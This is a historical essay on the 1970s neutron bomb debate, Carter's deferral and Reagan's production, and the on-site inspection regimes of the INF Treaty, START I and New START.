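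In Carte Blanche, a 1955 NATO exercise, planners assumed that the two sides would use 335 nuclear weapons within 48 hours, 268 of them on West German territory, and estimated 1.5 million dead and 3.5 million wounded. Soviet leaders could reasonably doubt that NATO would defend West Germany in this way. Supporters of the neutron bomb argued that a weapon that stopped tanks with less harm to surrounding towns would make NATO's nuclear threat more believable, and so make an attack less likely.

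The neutron bomb's benefit to West German civilians would have depended on how many warheads NATO fired. Vardamis quotes a press account in which officials said the army would fire a package of perhaps 30 to 50 nuclear shells and warheads, only some of them neutron weapons. At West Germany's average population density, about 1,200 people lived within 4,000 feet of any given point. Even if all the weapons were neutron weapons, 30 to 50 separate bursts would therefore have exposed roughly 35,000 to 60,000 civilians to 650 rads or more, unless they had fled or found good shelter. This would still have been far fewer casualties than in Carte Blanche.

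The most common objection was that the weapon would lower the threshold for nuclear war. Senator Mark Hatfield, who led the Senate opposition, said that its greater precision made it more tempting to use, and that a small nuclear exchange would probably not stay small. On this view, nuclear weapons that would devastate an ally at least made presidents hesitate. Supporters replied that only the president could authorize the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this decision would be so momentous that the type of warhead would hardly matter.

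This reply is hard to reconcile with the argument from deterrence. If the neutron bomb frightened Soviet planners more than older weapons did, it was because they thought NATO was more willing to use it. Both claims can be true, but only if the weapon deters enough attacks to offset that greater willingness. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack is 2 per cent and the chance of a nuclear response to it is 50 per cent, so the overall risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent. If neutron weapons raise the chance of a nuclear response to 75 per cent, the chance of an attack has to fall by a third, to 1.33 per cent, to keep the overall risk the same. Vardamis, who was not hostile to the weapon, expected it to add little to deterrence. If he was right, the critics had the stronger argument. He also noted that a future president might think less carefully than Carter about the difference between a small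 nuclear weapon and a large conventional one.

Other critics objected to how the weapon killed. A soldier at the edge of the radiation zone might feel ill within two hours and take weeks to die, and some newspapers compared the weapon to poison gas. Its defenders answered that fission weapons also burn, crush and irradiate people, and that one that killed fewer civilians was more humane. Cohen thought that using any weapon was immoral and that nuclear war was the worst immorality, so he concluded that deterring it was a duty. Comparing ways of dying could not settle the more important disagreement, which was over whether the weapon made nuclear war more or less likely.

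Some experts doubted that the neutron bomb would stop the tanks in time. Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, pointed out that soldiers who received ten times a lethal dose could go on fighting for about half an hour, and those who received just a lethal dose, for several hours. In Cohen's own figures for a burst at 1,500 feet, the circle of 8,000 rads covers only 39 per cent of the area of the circle of 650 rads, since (2,500/4,000)² = 0.39. If the tanks were spread evenly, about 60 per cent of the badly irradiated crews would be outside the inner circle, where crews would collapse quickly. These soldiers would know that they were probably dying and might have little reason to hold back.

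The Heritage Foundation thought that even troops who received the lower doses were unlikely to fight effectively, because of nausea and exhaustion. Vardamis, who took a middle view, thought the weapon would disable many crews but could not destroy an armoured attack by itself, and that NATO would probably use it together with fission warheads. Those warheads would undo part of the reduction in damage that made the weapon attractive to the allies. Kaplan (1978), in *Enhanced-Radiation Weapons*, also called the weapon one of doubtful utility that could lead to an all-out nuclear exchange.

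### A newspaper story and a one-vote majority, 1977

On 6 June 1977 *The Washington Post* ran a front-page article by Walter Pincus headlined "Neutron Killer Warhead Buried in ERDA Budget". ERDA was the Energy Research and Development Administration, which built American nuclear weapons. Pincus described the warhead as the first American battlefield nuclear weapon designed specifically to kill people with neutrons instead of destroying military installations with heat and blast.

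The article surprised Carter, who had been president for less than five months. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later admitted that the administration was unprepared for the reaction. The *Post* reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had not known about the money either, but Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, cites later research which found that Brown knew about the warhead but had not expected a controversy. The programme was less secret than the coverage suggested. The *Post* had described such weapons in 1959, and officials had testified publicly about the programme earlier in 1977, to little notice. Brown thought that without the Pincus articles the army would have deployed the warheads unnoticed.

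Opponents in Congress tried to remove the production money from the 1978 budget. Early in July the Senate debated the weapon behind closed doors and voted 43 to 42 to leave the decision to the president. On 12 July Carter told reporters that the neutron bomb "ought to be one of our options", though he had not yet decided whether to deploy it. He also wrote to Senator John Stennis that the weapon would strengthen deterrence.

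Both houses eventually voted down attempts to delete the funds, but they required the president to send Congress a statement on what the weapon would mean for arms control before ordering production. The two houses then had 45 days to block the order by a joint vote. Congress gave final authorisation in November with little debate. According to the Heritage Foundation, replacing a substantial part of the short-range warheads in Europe would have cost an estimated $2 billion to $4 billion over ten years.

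In August 1977 a poll found 44 per cent of Americans in favour of building the neutron bomb and 37 per cent against, but by 1978 the share against had risen to 47 per cent.

### Allies who wanted someone else to go first

The weapon made sense almost only in Europe, above all in West Germany. Carter did not want to order production and then find that no ally would take the warheads. He also wanted European leaders to share the political burden, so he asked them to commit to deployment first. They wanted him to decide on production first. For thirty years the United States had decided which nuclear weapons to make and the allies had accepted them, so European leaders could tell critics at home that they were only going along with the Americans.

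The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, supported the idea of the weapon but faced strong opposition in his own Social Democratic Party. His government insisted that at least one other ally on the European continent accept it too. This would spread the political burden and keep West Germany from being singled out for Soviet pressure.

The obvious candidates were unwilling. In the Netherlands, a campaign called "Stop the Neutron Bomb" collected more than a million signatures. The defence minister, Roelof Kruisinga, resigned in March 1978 because the cabinet would not reject the weapon outright. Parliament also opposed the weapon, and Dutch diplomats in Geneva said their government would "wholeheartedly welcome" a way of preventing its introduction. Norway and Denmark did not want it either.

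The Soviet Union meanwhile campaigned against the neutron bomb, which its propagandists called a capitalist bomb that killed people and preserved property. On 24 December 1977 Brezhnev proposed in *Pravda* that both sides renounce production, and warned that the Soviet Union would respond if the West went ahead. In January he wrote to the European heads of government in NATO. Carter replied that negotiators should deal with short-range nuclear weapons as a group, together with the SS-20, a new multiple-warhead Soviet missile that could reach all of Western Europe. The Soviet news agency TASS said the SS-20 had "no relation" to the neutron bomb.

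The Soviet campaign added to the protests, but it did not create all of the opposition. Neutral Sweden objected to both the neutron bomb and the Soviet SS-20. Nigerian diplomats said the weapon was especially dangerous because it might bring nuclear war closer, but did not claim it was crueller than larger nuclear weapons.

By March 1978 American and European officials had worked out a compromise. The United States would announce production, and NATO would offer to give up the weapon in return for Soviet concessions. If the Soviet Union refused, the allies would accept deployment, though some would do so only tacitly so that the Dutch government would not have to veto it. The officials planned to announce the compromise at a NATO meeting on 20 March.

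Carter read the draft, found the European assurances too vague and cancelled the meeting. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he decided against production during a fishing trip in Georgia, and the decision stunned his senior advisers. In early April Richard Burt of *The New York Times* reported that Carter had decided to give up the weapon. The White House denied the report. A few days after the final decision, Burt said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television discussion *Carter and the Neutron Bomb* that Carter had leaned towards outright cancellation until the end of March and changed his mind only after an urgent cable from Schmidt, protests in Congress and pressure from his own advisers.

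### The terms of the deferral

On 7 April 1978, Carter (1978) announced in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, "I have decided to defer production of weapons with enhanced radiation effects." The final decision would come later and depend on "the degree to which the Soviet Union shows restraint" in its arms programmes and in forces that threatened the United States and Western Europe.

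Carter also ordered the Pentagon to keep modernising the Lance warhead and the eight-inch shell, "leaving open the option of installing the enhanced radiation elements". He did not permanently renounce the weapon or set a deadline. He did not say what kind of Soviet restraint would be enough, such as fewer SS-20s or fewer tanks, so Moscow could not know how to prevent production.

Senator Sam Nunn, who had led the weapon's supporters in the Senate, called this an "invisible bargaining chip". He argued that the Soviet Union would not give up missiles and tanks it already had in exchange for a weapon the United States lacked the courage to build. Brezhnev's response partly supported his argument. Brezhnev answered the deferral with his own pledge not to start production, but the Soviet Union continued to deploy SS-20s.

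Reactions to the postponement were mostly hostile. A Paris newspaper wrote that Carter had given in to Brezhnev, and Ford attacked the decision. Schmidt, who had privately won his cabinet's support for deployment, was deeply embarrassed. According to ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats, he had used much of his political capital to persuade his own party. But 62 members of the House had signed a letter supporting the president, and Owen recalled in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons* that as British foreign secretary he had called the postponement "absolutely right" in the circumstances.

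### Why Carter deferred

Journalists at the time often attributed the decision to Carter's moral feelings. Burt said that Carter had never liked the weapon and that it clashed with his wish, declared in his inaugural address, to rid the world of nuclear weapons. The historian Gaddis Smith later wrote that no other major decision of Carter's presidency rested so much on personal judgment.

Others blamed the allies, arguing that if no European government would openly ask for the warheads, Carter would have been paying for weapons he had nowhere to deploy. But Nunn and Seymour Weiss, a former State Department official, both said after the deferral that the allies had been ready to accept the compromise, though Nunn admitted that officials had told him the opposite two weeks before the decision. American officials had also asked the Europeans for exactly the position they finally took, so the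 vagueness that bothered Carter came partly from his own negotiators.

Viola rejects both explanations on the basis of declassified documents. He argues that Carter thought the weapon had little military value, feared that using it would lead to a wider nuclear war, and concluded after ten months that its political drawbacks outweighed its military benefits. In Viola's view, Carter's ambivalence produced a confused policy that weakened the American position in NATO.

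The documents count most strongly against the moral explanation, because a president who found the weapon uniquely immoral would hardly have had its parts made. In October 1978 Carter ordered production of the new Lance warhead and eight-inch shell as fission weapons that the army could convert to neutron weapons by inserting a component, and he ordered some of that component's parts. Newspapers reported this at the time, but Viola shows how far the work went. In March 1980 Carter told Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, that "we are still building the neutron bomb", including the containers for tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen that it needs. Viola therefore dates the start of production to Carter's presidency, although workers did not yet assemble complete neutron warheads.

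Viola's evidence against the allied explanation is less convincing. In August 1978, four months after the deferral, Carter wrote to Brzezinski that he would be willing to produce and deploy the weapon if the Europeans committed to accepting it, the condition he had set from the beginning. This willingness is hard to reconcile with a belief that the weapon was nearly useless, unless Carter expected the Europeans never to agree. Political risk and allied reluctance were probably parts of the same problem. The risk was high because no European leader would share it publicly, and Carter's own doubts about the weapon made him unwilling to take it alone.

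### The proposed treaty ban

On 9 March 1978, while NATO was still working on its compromise, the Soviet Union and seven allied governments submitted a draft convention to the disarmament committee in Geneva. The United Nations (1978) reprinted the draft in its disarmament yearbook. Article I would have committed each party "not to produce, stockpile, deploy anywhere or use nuclear neutron weapons". The convention would have had unlimited duration and been open to all states. The draft left blank the number of ratifications needed to bring it into force.

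The draft did not define a neutron weapon. All nuclear weapons emit neutrons, and neutron weapons differ only in degree, so a state could have argued that a warhead with a somewhat lower radiation output fell outside the ban. The draft also did not prohibit development or testing, so a party could have designed a neutron warhead, tested it underground and kept the plans ready, which would have made a breakout much quicker.

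Article II provided for weak verification. Each party would rely on its national technical means, and the parties would consult one another about any problems. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties would have to cooperate with any investigation the Council started. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar complaints procedure. The Soviet Union and the United States could each veto Security Council decisions, so either could block an investigation.

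Satellites could count Lance launchers and howitzers, but a launcher looks the same whether it carries a fission or a neutron warhead. After Carter's order of October 1978 the problem was harder still, because the army could turn one type into the other by adding a component. Inspectors would have had to look inside the warheads or measure their radiation, and neither superpower allowed that at the time. The draft had no equivalent of the SALT II counting rule to get around this problem.

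According to the yearbook's account of the debate, Western governments mainly objected that the treaty would in practice restrict only NATO, the side facing large tank armies, and they hardly argued about verification. The American delegates called the proposal a propaganda exercise that ignored the SS-20 and the thousands of short-range nuclear weapons already in Europe. The British delegates said that Moscow was attacking a weapon nobody had deployed while deploying devastating new weapons of its own.

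The two sides also disagreed about what kind of weapon it was. The Soviet Union called it a new weapon of mass destruction, comparable to chemical and biological weapons, and argued that states could ban a weapon more easily before it entered their arsenals. The United States replied that the neutron bomb was an ordinary nuclear weapon based on known principles, and therefore belonged in general talks on nuclear arms. The Western description was technically more accurate, but it did not address the Soviet argument about timing, since those general talks did not yet exist and the United States was preparing to produce the weapon.

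The committee never agreed on the convention. A UN special session on disarmament in May and June 1978 left the weapon out of its final document, although the Soviet Union had proposed a paragraph on it. After the Reagan administration announced production in 1981, supporters of a ban turned to the UN General Assembly, where a draft resolution that year asked the Geneva committee to start negotiating without delay on a convention against the production, stockpiling, deployment and use of neutron weapons.

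The Assembly can recommend such talks but cannot force states to hold them. The UN General Assembly's *Prohibition of the nuclear neutron weapon* (1983), a resolution dated by its publication, passed in December 1982 by 81 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The next resolution of the same title (UN General Assembly, 1983) passed a year later by 74 to 12, with 57 abstentions. By the time of a later one (UN General Assembly, 1985), the vote was 70 to 11, with 65 abstentions, so fewer than half of the participating states, counting abstentions, now supported it. Over these years states moved mainly to abstention rather than opposition, perhaps because the warheads were in American depots and the missiles arriving in Europe seemed more urgent.

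### Production and storage under Reagan

Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said in February 1981, within weeks of taking office, that the United States would very probably want to deploy the neutron bomb in Europe. The allies did not want to repeat the argument of 1978. In 1979 they had agreed to accept new American cruise missiles and Pershing II missiles in response to the SS-20, and these already faced large protests. According to ADST, the embarrassment over the neutron bomb had made the Carter administration more determined to carry out the 1979 decision.

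Reagan ordered production without seeking the European commitment that Carter had failed to secure, and kept the finished warheads in the United States. EBSCO's *The United States Announces Production of Neutron Bombs* dates Weinberger's announcement to 10 August 1981. Weinberger said that assembly had begun and that the weapons, once ready, could be overseas within hours. Schmidt and NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, endorsed the decision, which carried little political risk for them because no European parliament had to vote on warheads stored in the United States.

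Storing the warheads in the United States also weakened the military case for them. They were supposed to stop a sudden armoured attack, but flying them to Europe in a crisis would take time and might look like preparation for nuclear war. An allied government that had refused them in peacetime would then have had to accept them within hours, under far greater pressure. Storage in the United States did, however, protect them from a Soviet strike on NATO's forward nuclear depots, which Vardamis had mentioned as a possible response.

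Production went quickly, helped by the parts and convertible designs from Carter's time. By outside estimates, the United States built about 380 neutron warheads for Lance and about 325 neutron shells for the eight-inch howitzer. The total of about 700 was equal to about a tenth of the American short-range arsenal in Europe at its peak. Livermore also designed a smaller neutron shell for the army's 155-millimetre guns, which were far more common than the eight-inch howitzers. But the government chose a fission shell for these guns that the army could convert to a neutron shell by adding a component, the same approach Carter had taken with the larger weapons in 1978.

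## Inspectors at missile bases and factories, 1987 to 2023

By the time the neutron warheads were in storage, the argument in Europe had shifted to longer-range missiles. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the Pershing II and cruise missiles planned for Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and two older types, the SS-4 and SS-5. Soviet negotiators rejected the offer, and in November 1983 they walked out of the talks as the first American missiles arrived. Four years later, in the INF Treaty, Moscow accepted those terms and more, and also let American inspectors into its missile bases for the first time.

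### What changed in Moscow

Part of the change began among Soviet officers. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 of a war in Europe. Soviet plans assumed that armies would advance 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that on a nuclear battlefield they would advance less than 50, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Communist Party doctrine still required planners' scenarios to end in victory, so these findings had little effect on policy until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985.

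Gorbachev thought the arms race was dangerous and was ruining the Soviet economy. He also feared the Pershing II, which Soviet leaders believed could destroy their command posts before they could react, and he called it "a gun pressed to our temple". In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000, starting with medium-range missiles in Europe and half of the strategic weapons. The General Staff had written the plan, and some of those who drafted it expected Washington to refuse, but Gorbachev was more serious about it than they were.

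In October 1986 Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik and agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, which reprints the treaty with a history of the talks. But he would sign a treaty only if the United States also accepted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence in space. Over the following months Soviet scientists helped convince him that the system was unlikely to work. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that a separate treaty on medium-range missiles had to come soon if Gorbachev wanted a larger one while Reagan was still president. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand for limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative.

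Inspection was probably one of the easier concessions Gorbachev could make. The United States had been proposing it for more than 30 years, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history (Harahan, 2019), so accepting it was an obvious way to show good faith. The inspectors would also visit bases that were about to lose their missiles. States had already tried inspection on a small scale. Under the Stockholm Document of September 1986, 35 states let teams of four officers from other states observe their large military exercises, with no right to refuse them. The states carried out only five such inspections in 1987.

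The Soviet military objected more strongly to losing the SS-23 missile. Soviet crews had tested it to only 400 kilometres, and the treaty's lower limit was 500, but the American secretary of state, George Shultz, insisted on including it. Gorbachev agreed in April 1987, at a meeting he did not let his chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, join until the subject was closed. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". A few weeks later a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed next to Red Square, which gave Gorbachev a reason to replace Sokolov. The treaty depended heavily on Gorbachev being willing and able to overrule his own armed forces.

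### Why Washington grew cautious

In late March 1987 the Soviet side proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". Savranskaya and Blanton write that this went well beyond what the United States was then proposing or willing to accept. American governments had asked for inspections for decades with little prospect of getting them, and now they had to consider what Soviet officers would see in the United States.

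Soviet inspectors would gain the same rights in America that American inspectors gained in the Soviet Union. American missile plants belonged to private companies that also worked on other secret projects, and neither the companies nor the intelligence agencies wanted Soviet officers inspecting them on demand. Baker lists similar pressures across nuclear verification talks, including the protection of commercial secrets, privacy rights and a wish to avoid new legislation. The worry about spying shaped the On-Site Inspection Agency, which Reagan created in January 1988 to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors. The FBI director chose one of its three deputy directors, who was responsible for counterintelligence.

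The final treaty was narrower than the Soviet offer. Inspectors could visit declared sites, including those that had since closed, but could not demand to see suspicious buildings elsewhere. This left a gap for secret stores, similar to the gap in nuclear safeguards that Iraq exploited. The gap was easier to accept because the treaty banned all the missiles it covered. After the last one was gone, neither side could train with such missiles, test them or move them by road without breaking the treaty, so a single satellite photograph of one would be evidence of cheating.

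### Declaring and counting the missiles

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. Each side first declared the missiles, launchers and support equipment it had as of 1 November 1987, and gave the dimensions of each type and the coordinates and site plan of each base. For the SS-20 base at Postavy, for example, the Soviet Union declared nine missiles and nine launchers, and gave the location to the nearest second of latitude and longitude.

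Both sides had to update the figures when the treaty took effect and every six months after that. They also had to report each transfer of a missile between sites within 48 hours of completing it. Until the missiles were destroyed, they had to be at declared sites or in transit between them. A government could still hide undeclared missiles, but if the other side saw even one outside those places, it could prove a violation without knowing the total number.

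In July and August 1988 the inspectors made their first visits, called baseline inspections, to compare the declarations with what was on the ground. Harahan counts 130 sites on the Soviet side, including some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 on the American side, including some in five West European countries. American teams made 114 baseline inspections and 16 visits to sites the Soviet Union had already closed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American military aircraft flew in and out of Moscow every day. Fifty Soviet inspectors landed in California on 1 July, and a page by International Information Programs, a US government service, lists a former cruise missile plant in San Diego among the places they came to see.

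The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* mentions simple tools: tape measures, flashlights, weighing scales and cameras. A team of up to ten could enter any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold the smallest banned item, and could post people at the exits while the others searched. Inspectors could look only at the outside of anything too small to hold that item, which kept them out of desks, filing cabinets and most laboratories. On the Soviet side, the smallest items included the first stage of the SS-12 missile, which was 4.38 metres long.

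Inspectors could not take their own photographs. If something looked doubtful, they asked their escorts to photograph it with the team's instant camera, which produced two prints, one for each side. At the end of the inspection they wrote a report in English and Russian, and both team leaders signed it. Richter points out in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that inspectors had no authority to judge whether the other side was complying. They recorded what they had counted and measured and left the interpretation to their governments, which kept disputes about the treaty from breaking out during inspections.

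### Destroying the missiles in front of witnesses

The two sides brought the missiles from about 160 sites to a few elimination centres. They moved whole units at a time, so neither side could give up only a base's oldest missiles and keep a working battery there. Teams of up to 20 inspectors checked the types and numbers on arrival, then watched crews burn, explode or crush the rocket stages and cut cruise missiles in two. Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles in the first six months by launching them without warheads. The Soviet Union destroyed its first missiles at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia, on 22 July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

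By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Because the Soviet Union had more than twice as many to destroy, negotiators needed a schedule that did not leave the United States exposed halfway through, a problem that Baruch and Gromyko had failed to solve in 1946. The negotiators measured progress by the number of warheads the remaining missiles could carry. After 29 months, each side's missiles in the longer-range group could carry no more than 200 warheads in total. An SS-20 carried three warheads and a Pershing II one, so the Soviet Union could keep at most 66 SS-20s while the United States could keep 200 Pershings and cruise missiles. Both had to eliminate all missiles in this group by the end of the third year.

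The treaty did not require either side to destroy nuclear warheads, and Richter notes that it had no provisions for counting or dismantling them. Before destroying a missile, either side could remove and keep its nuclear device and guidance system. Soviet and American warhead stockpiles could therefore have stayed the same size, although the warheads no longer had those missiles to carry them.

### Visits at short notice

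After the baseline count, each side could make 20 surprise visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 over 13 years. Each side used all 60 of the visits it was allowed in the first three years.

The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice before a team landed, but did not name the site. The team leader named it between 4 and 24 hours after landing. Within one hour the host had to stop any banned missile or launcher from leaving that site, and within nine hours it had to get the team there. The inspection could last up to 24 hours, plus eight more if the escorts agreed. An SS-20 travelled on a large truck, and a crew with one hour's warning could have driven it off the site. But before the announcement the host could not know which of more than a hundred sites to clear, and a satellite might have photographed trucks leaving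 in a hurry.

Keeping to the timetable in allied countries also required those countries' cooperation. The United States signed a separate agreement with the five West European states that hosted its missiles. Their officials had 90 minutes to approve an inspection aircraft's flight plan, and they handled the roads and police escorts on the way to the base. The treaty had two parties, but inspections took place in nine states. After the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, six of its successors had sites open to inspection, and the United States had to arrange points of entry and communications with the new governments.

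In December 1988, after about 150 inspections, the agency's director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, told a reporter in Latvia that the Soviet side was carrying out the treaty "irreproachably", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. Baker finds no known major failure of verification under the INF Treaty or the two later treaties that used the same methods, and says that verification detected the few known attempts at serious violations. But the right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, so the United States could not send inspectors when it later accused Russia of testing a banned missile.

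### The factory gate at Votkinsk

Destroying existing missiles would have achieved little if a factory could make more. The plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 kilometres put it outside the treaty. American negotiators feared that new SS-20s might leave the plant labelled as SS-25s.

The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the Votkinsk plant and watch its gate day and night for up to 13 years. The Soviet Union received the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. American factories no longer made a similar missile, so the Soviet inspectors had less to look for, but Moscow wanted equal treatment. The first American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk in early July 1988.

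Votkinsk could use only one road and one railway line for large shipments, and they had to pass within 50 metres of each other. Sensors covered at most two other exits. The inspectors weighed and measured each vehicle to see whether it could hold an SS-20 or the longest stage of one, and let smaller vehicles pass. If a vehicle was big enough but the plant said it held no missile, the inspectors could look inside. If the plant declared a missile, they measured its launch canister, the sealed tube in which the missile travelled, and could scan the contents with imaging equipment. Eight times a year they could have the front of a canister opened and measure the rocket stages inside. With permission, they could also travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant, but the treaty allowed this only for leisure.

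*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls the two missiles "externally identical", but the treaty text supports a weaker claim. Article VI allowed a country to produce a permitted missile with one stage that was "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, provided that none of its other stages resembled a banned one. The article did not name the SS-25 or identify the stage. The similarity was therefore limited to a single stage, and an inspector who could see the whole missile could tell the types apart with a measuring device.

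Inspectors had difficulty telling the missiles apart because they usually saw only the canister. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes the SS-25 as slightly larger than the SS-20, so an SS-20 might fit inside an SS-25 canister. To check for this, the monitors at Votkinsk opened a few canisters a year. American negotiators wanted a way to check the canisters on launch trucks at missile bases without opening every one.

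### Telling one warhead from three

Inspectors counted neutrons to tell whether a canister held an SS-20 or an SS-25. The plutonium in a warhead constantly emits neutrons, which pass through the canister wall. An SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 had one, so a canister holding an SS-20 should give a different and generally stronger neutron pattern.

In the summer of 1989 an American team visited two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and one with SS-25s, and measured both types from outside. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark for later inspections. In December 1989 the two governments agreed on a procedure for former SS-20 bases that now held SS-25s. Inspectors would set up their detector beside a missile canister and compare the reading with the benchmark. The missile passed if the two differed by no more than 50 per cent; otherwise, the host had to open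 the canister and show what was inside.

If an SS-25 gave a benchmark of 100 neutrons a minute at the detector, a reading between 50 and 150 would pass. Three warheads of the same type would give roughly 300, far outside the range, so the method could tolerate considerable variation in distance, equipment and warhead design. It also needed only a rough total, so an inspector could learn little from it about how the warhead worked.

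A cheater could have brought an SS-20's reading close to that of an SS-25 by loading the missile with a single warhead, or by putting shielding between its three warheads and the detector. After measuring all the canisters, the inspectors therefore had the right to choose one at random and have it opened, whatever its reading.

The treaty also made use of satellites. In the SALT agreements the two sides had promised not to interfere with satellites, and now they also agreed to put missiles where satellites could see them. For three years, or until a treaty on strategic weapons took effect if that came sooner, each side could ask the other six times a year to display the long-range mobile missiles at one base. Within six hours the host had to open the roofs of the garages and bring the missiles out on their launchers, and it had to leave them in the open until 12 hours after the request.

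### START I and missiles that stayed legal

The INF system served as a trial for inspections of long-range missiles, where both governments had more to lose. They signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991, and it took effect in 1994. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, by the treaty's method of counting, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspectors now mostly counted weapons that each side was allowed to keep, so the presence of a missile at a base was no longer proof of a violation by itself.

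START I required permanent serial numbers, called unique identifiers, on missiles for mobile launchers. Suppose a country declares 50 mobile missiles but has 55. Without serial numbers, an inspector who sees ten of them at one base cannot tell whether they are among the 50. With serial numbers, the inspector can check each missile against the declared list. An extra missile either has a number that is not on the list or repeats the number of a missile that is supposed to be elsewhere. The country can still hide the extra missiles, but it risks detection if it keeps them with the legal ones, where its crews could most easily maintain and practise with them.

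START I also required the two sides to share telemetry openly, with a few exceptions. Telemetry is the data a missile broadcasts during a flight test, such as its acceleration and the moment each stage separates, so that its designers can see how it performed. SALT II had banned encrypting this data only where encryption impeded verification, which left the two sides to argue about what counted as impeding it. From the acceleration and fuel use, analysts could work out how heavy a load a missile could lift. They could also see how many times it carried out the steps for releasing a warhead.

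There were a dozen kinds of inspection and exhibition. Inspectors could check updated data, count the warheads on a missile, watch the conversion or destruction of launchers, and visit a mobile missile base after its launchers had returned from an exercise. Monitors also stayed at the gate in Votkinsk. The negotiators tried to settle every practical question beforehand. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists two satellite navigation receivers for each team, supplied by the host, each with 16 spare batteries and instruction manuals in English and Russian. It also lists a neutron detector. Without such detailed provisions, an inspector with a dead battery and an unfriendly escort could have lost most of a 24-hour visit.

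START I mostly counted warheads by attribution. Each type of missile had an agreed number of warheads, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many. Inspectors looked under a nose cone mainly to check that the missile didn't carry more. This was close to the SALT II rule, and it worked because satellites could count the missiles.

### The limits and counting rules of New START

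START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011 and gave each side seven years to meet three limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists them.

| What the treaty limited | Maximum for each side |
|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber | 1,550 |
| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 700 |
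| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers | 800 |

The third limit was meant to slow a breakout. A country with 700 loaded launchers and several hundred empty ones could have expanded its force quickly by loading the empty ones with missiles from storage. The treaty did not limit stored missiles, but it allowed a side with 700 deployed launchers only about a hundred spares. It also banned systems for rapidly reloading launchers.

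For missiles, New START replaced attribution with the actual number of warheads on board. If a country has 400 missiles that can each carry three warheads but has loaded only one on each, an attribution of three gives 400 × 3 = 1,200 warheads, while the New START count is 400. The new rule was more accurate and let a country reduce its total by removing warheads without scrapping missiles. It also made verification harder, because satellites could not count the warheads and inspectors had to check them on site.

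Bombers were an exception. Each counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20 bombs or cruise missiles. Both countries normally kept these weapons in storage, so an inspector who looked inside a bomber would have found none, and the negotiators chose one as an arbitrary number. A country with 60 bombers and 1,490 warheads on missiles would be at the limit of 1,550, but if each bomber could carry 16 weapons, the country could deliver 1,490 + 60 × 16 = 2,450.

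Stored warheads did not count, so a country could remove two warheads from a missile, keep them nearby and put them back after leaving the treaty.

### A warhead count from notice to report

New START reduced the many kinds of inspection to two. Each side could make ten "Type One" visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and eight "Type Two" visits to places such as storage and repair sites that held only non-deployed ones. Monitors were no longer stationed at the gate in Votkinsk, but Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant, so that American satellites could follow it. Serial numbers now covered all the missiles and bombers.

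To count warheads at a missile base, the inspecting country gave the host at least 32 hours' notice before its team landed at an agreed airport. The team leader named the base only after landing. The host then had to keep the weapons at that base where they were and take the team there.

At the base, the escorts briefed the inspectors on the missiles present and the number of warheads on each. The host had to give these numbers before it knew which missile the inspectors would check, so it risked being caught if it understated any of them.

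The team then chose one missile. The host's crew covered the warheads at its front end, then exposed that end to the inspectors. The covers hid each warhead's shape and surface but had to leave the number evident. If the escorts had declared three warheads, the inspectors should have been able to count three covered objects.

When the host said that another object on the missile was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. A reading no higher than the natural background supported the host's statement. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports that American inspectors had recently used a new model in Russia for the first time. The new model only had to show that an object was not a warhead, which was easier than the INF detector's task of distinguishing one warhead from three.

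Finally, the two teams wrote and signed a report of what the inspectors had seen, including any disagreement, and the inspectors flew home. The inspectors' government compared the count with the briefing and with the data the two sides exchanged twice a year. A joint commission dealt with anything the teams could not resolve.

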